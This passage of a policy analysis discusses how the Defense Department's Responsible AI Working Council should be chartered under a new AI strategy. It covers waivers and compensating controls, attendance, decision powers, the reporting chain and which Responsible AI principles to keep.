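Waivers may be the most useful subject for the council. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy doesn't mention any compensating controls for requirements the Barrier Removal Board waives. If the Army got a waiver from a testing rule for a target recognition tool, the strategy wouldn't require anyone to add a different check or to tell the Navy, which might be buying the same tool. Even without the power to block waivers, the council could keep a list of them and suggest cheaper safeguards, such as a trial with a small unit before wider use.

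Some of the council's former work, such as disputes over test data, now has a faster route than the council could probably offer. The strategy lets the CDAO direct the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and a component that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to the Under Secretary within seven days.

Attendance may become a problem because the CDAO must lead the assessment team, the sandbox task force and the council, and largely the same component officials would attend the first two. With so few people in the Responsible AI Division, the CDAO might do better to hold council meetings on the same day as the team's, or to make the council a working group under the team. Making it a working group would link the council to a law, but the team ends on 31 December 2030, so the charter would have to cover what happens to the council after that.

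### Should the council advise or decide?

Leaving the council as an advisory body would be easiest, but it would invite Hegseth's complaint about councils that never decide anything. Letting it decide which systems the department may use would be unrealistic, because the Barrier Removal Board could waive the council's rulings.

A middle course would let the council decide a few routine matters. The strategy calls for faster reciprocity in authorizations to operate, where one office accepts another's security approval of a system. The council could do the same for Responsible AI assessments by agreeing on when the Navy may rely on an Air Force assessment. This would spare components some repeated work, so it should appeal to people on both sides of the argument about speed. The members' superiors would need to delegate that decision to them in the charter.

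### Whom should the council report to?

The Pathway's reporting chain ended with the Deputy Secretary, but the CDAO now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Michael told Congress that the realignment was meant to end a fragmented system and keep innovation bodies from working at cross-purposes. The same reasoning supports a forum where components can compare their work, provided that the forum produces results.

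The Chief Technology Officer (CTO) Action Group is an obvious place to send disputes. It exists to help the Under Secretary, who is also the CTO, make decisions, and it reviews the services' progress every quarter. The group replaced three older councils that Hegseth abolished in January. The Responsible AI Working Council was not one of the three.

But its purpose is to deliver new technology quickly, and Hegseth said in the speech that people who want to block progress "can work somewhere else". A colonel might hesitate to bring it a safety problem that could delay a project. The charter could reduce this risk by letting the General Counsel or the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation refer a problem to the Deputy Secretary as well. It could also adopt the seven-day limit from the strategy's rule on data, so that a referral would not lead to another slow committee cycle.

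### Which version of Responsible AI should it apply?

A charter that used only Hegseth's definition would leave the council little to do. The CDAO is already responsible for measuring objectivity, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the contract wording. Questions about whether a use is lawful would go mainly to lawyers. But a charter that simply repeated the 2021 tenets would conflict with the order to align AI policy with the strategy. The January memorandum on innovation gives the CDAO another reason to update the council's founding document, because it directs officials to revise all department charters and memoranda to match its policy.

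The most workable approach is probably to keep the older principles and tenets that are compatible with the strategy, as most are, and list the exceptions. Hegseth has not objected to training users, keeping auditable records or being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Some of these practices may matter more under the new policy, because once a contract allows any lawful use, the department can't rely on the vendor's terms to rule out uses that are legal but unwise.

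The council could start by drawing up that list. In 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the CDAO review existing guidance and decide what to remove or incorporate into its AI policy. Council members are well placed to find the relevant documents in their own organizations and point out the conflicts. They would also have to tell the CDAO which of the remaining lines of effort in the Pathway are worth finishing.
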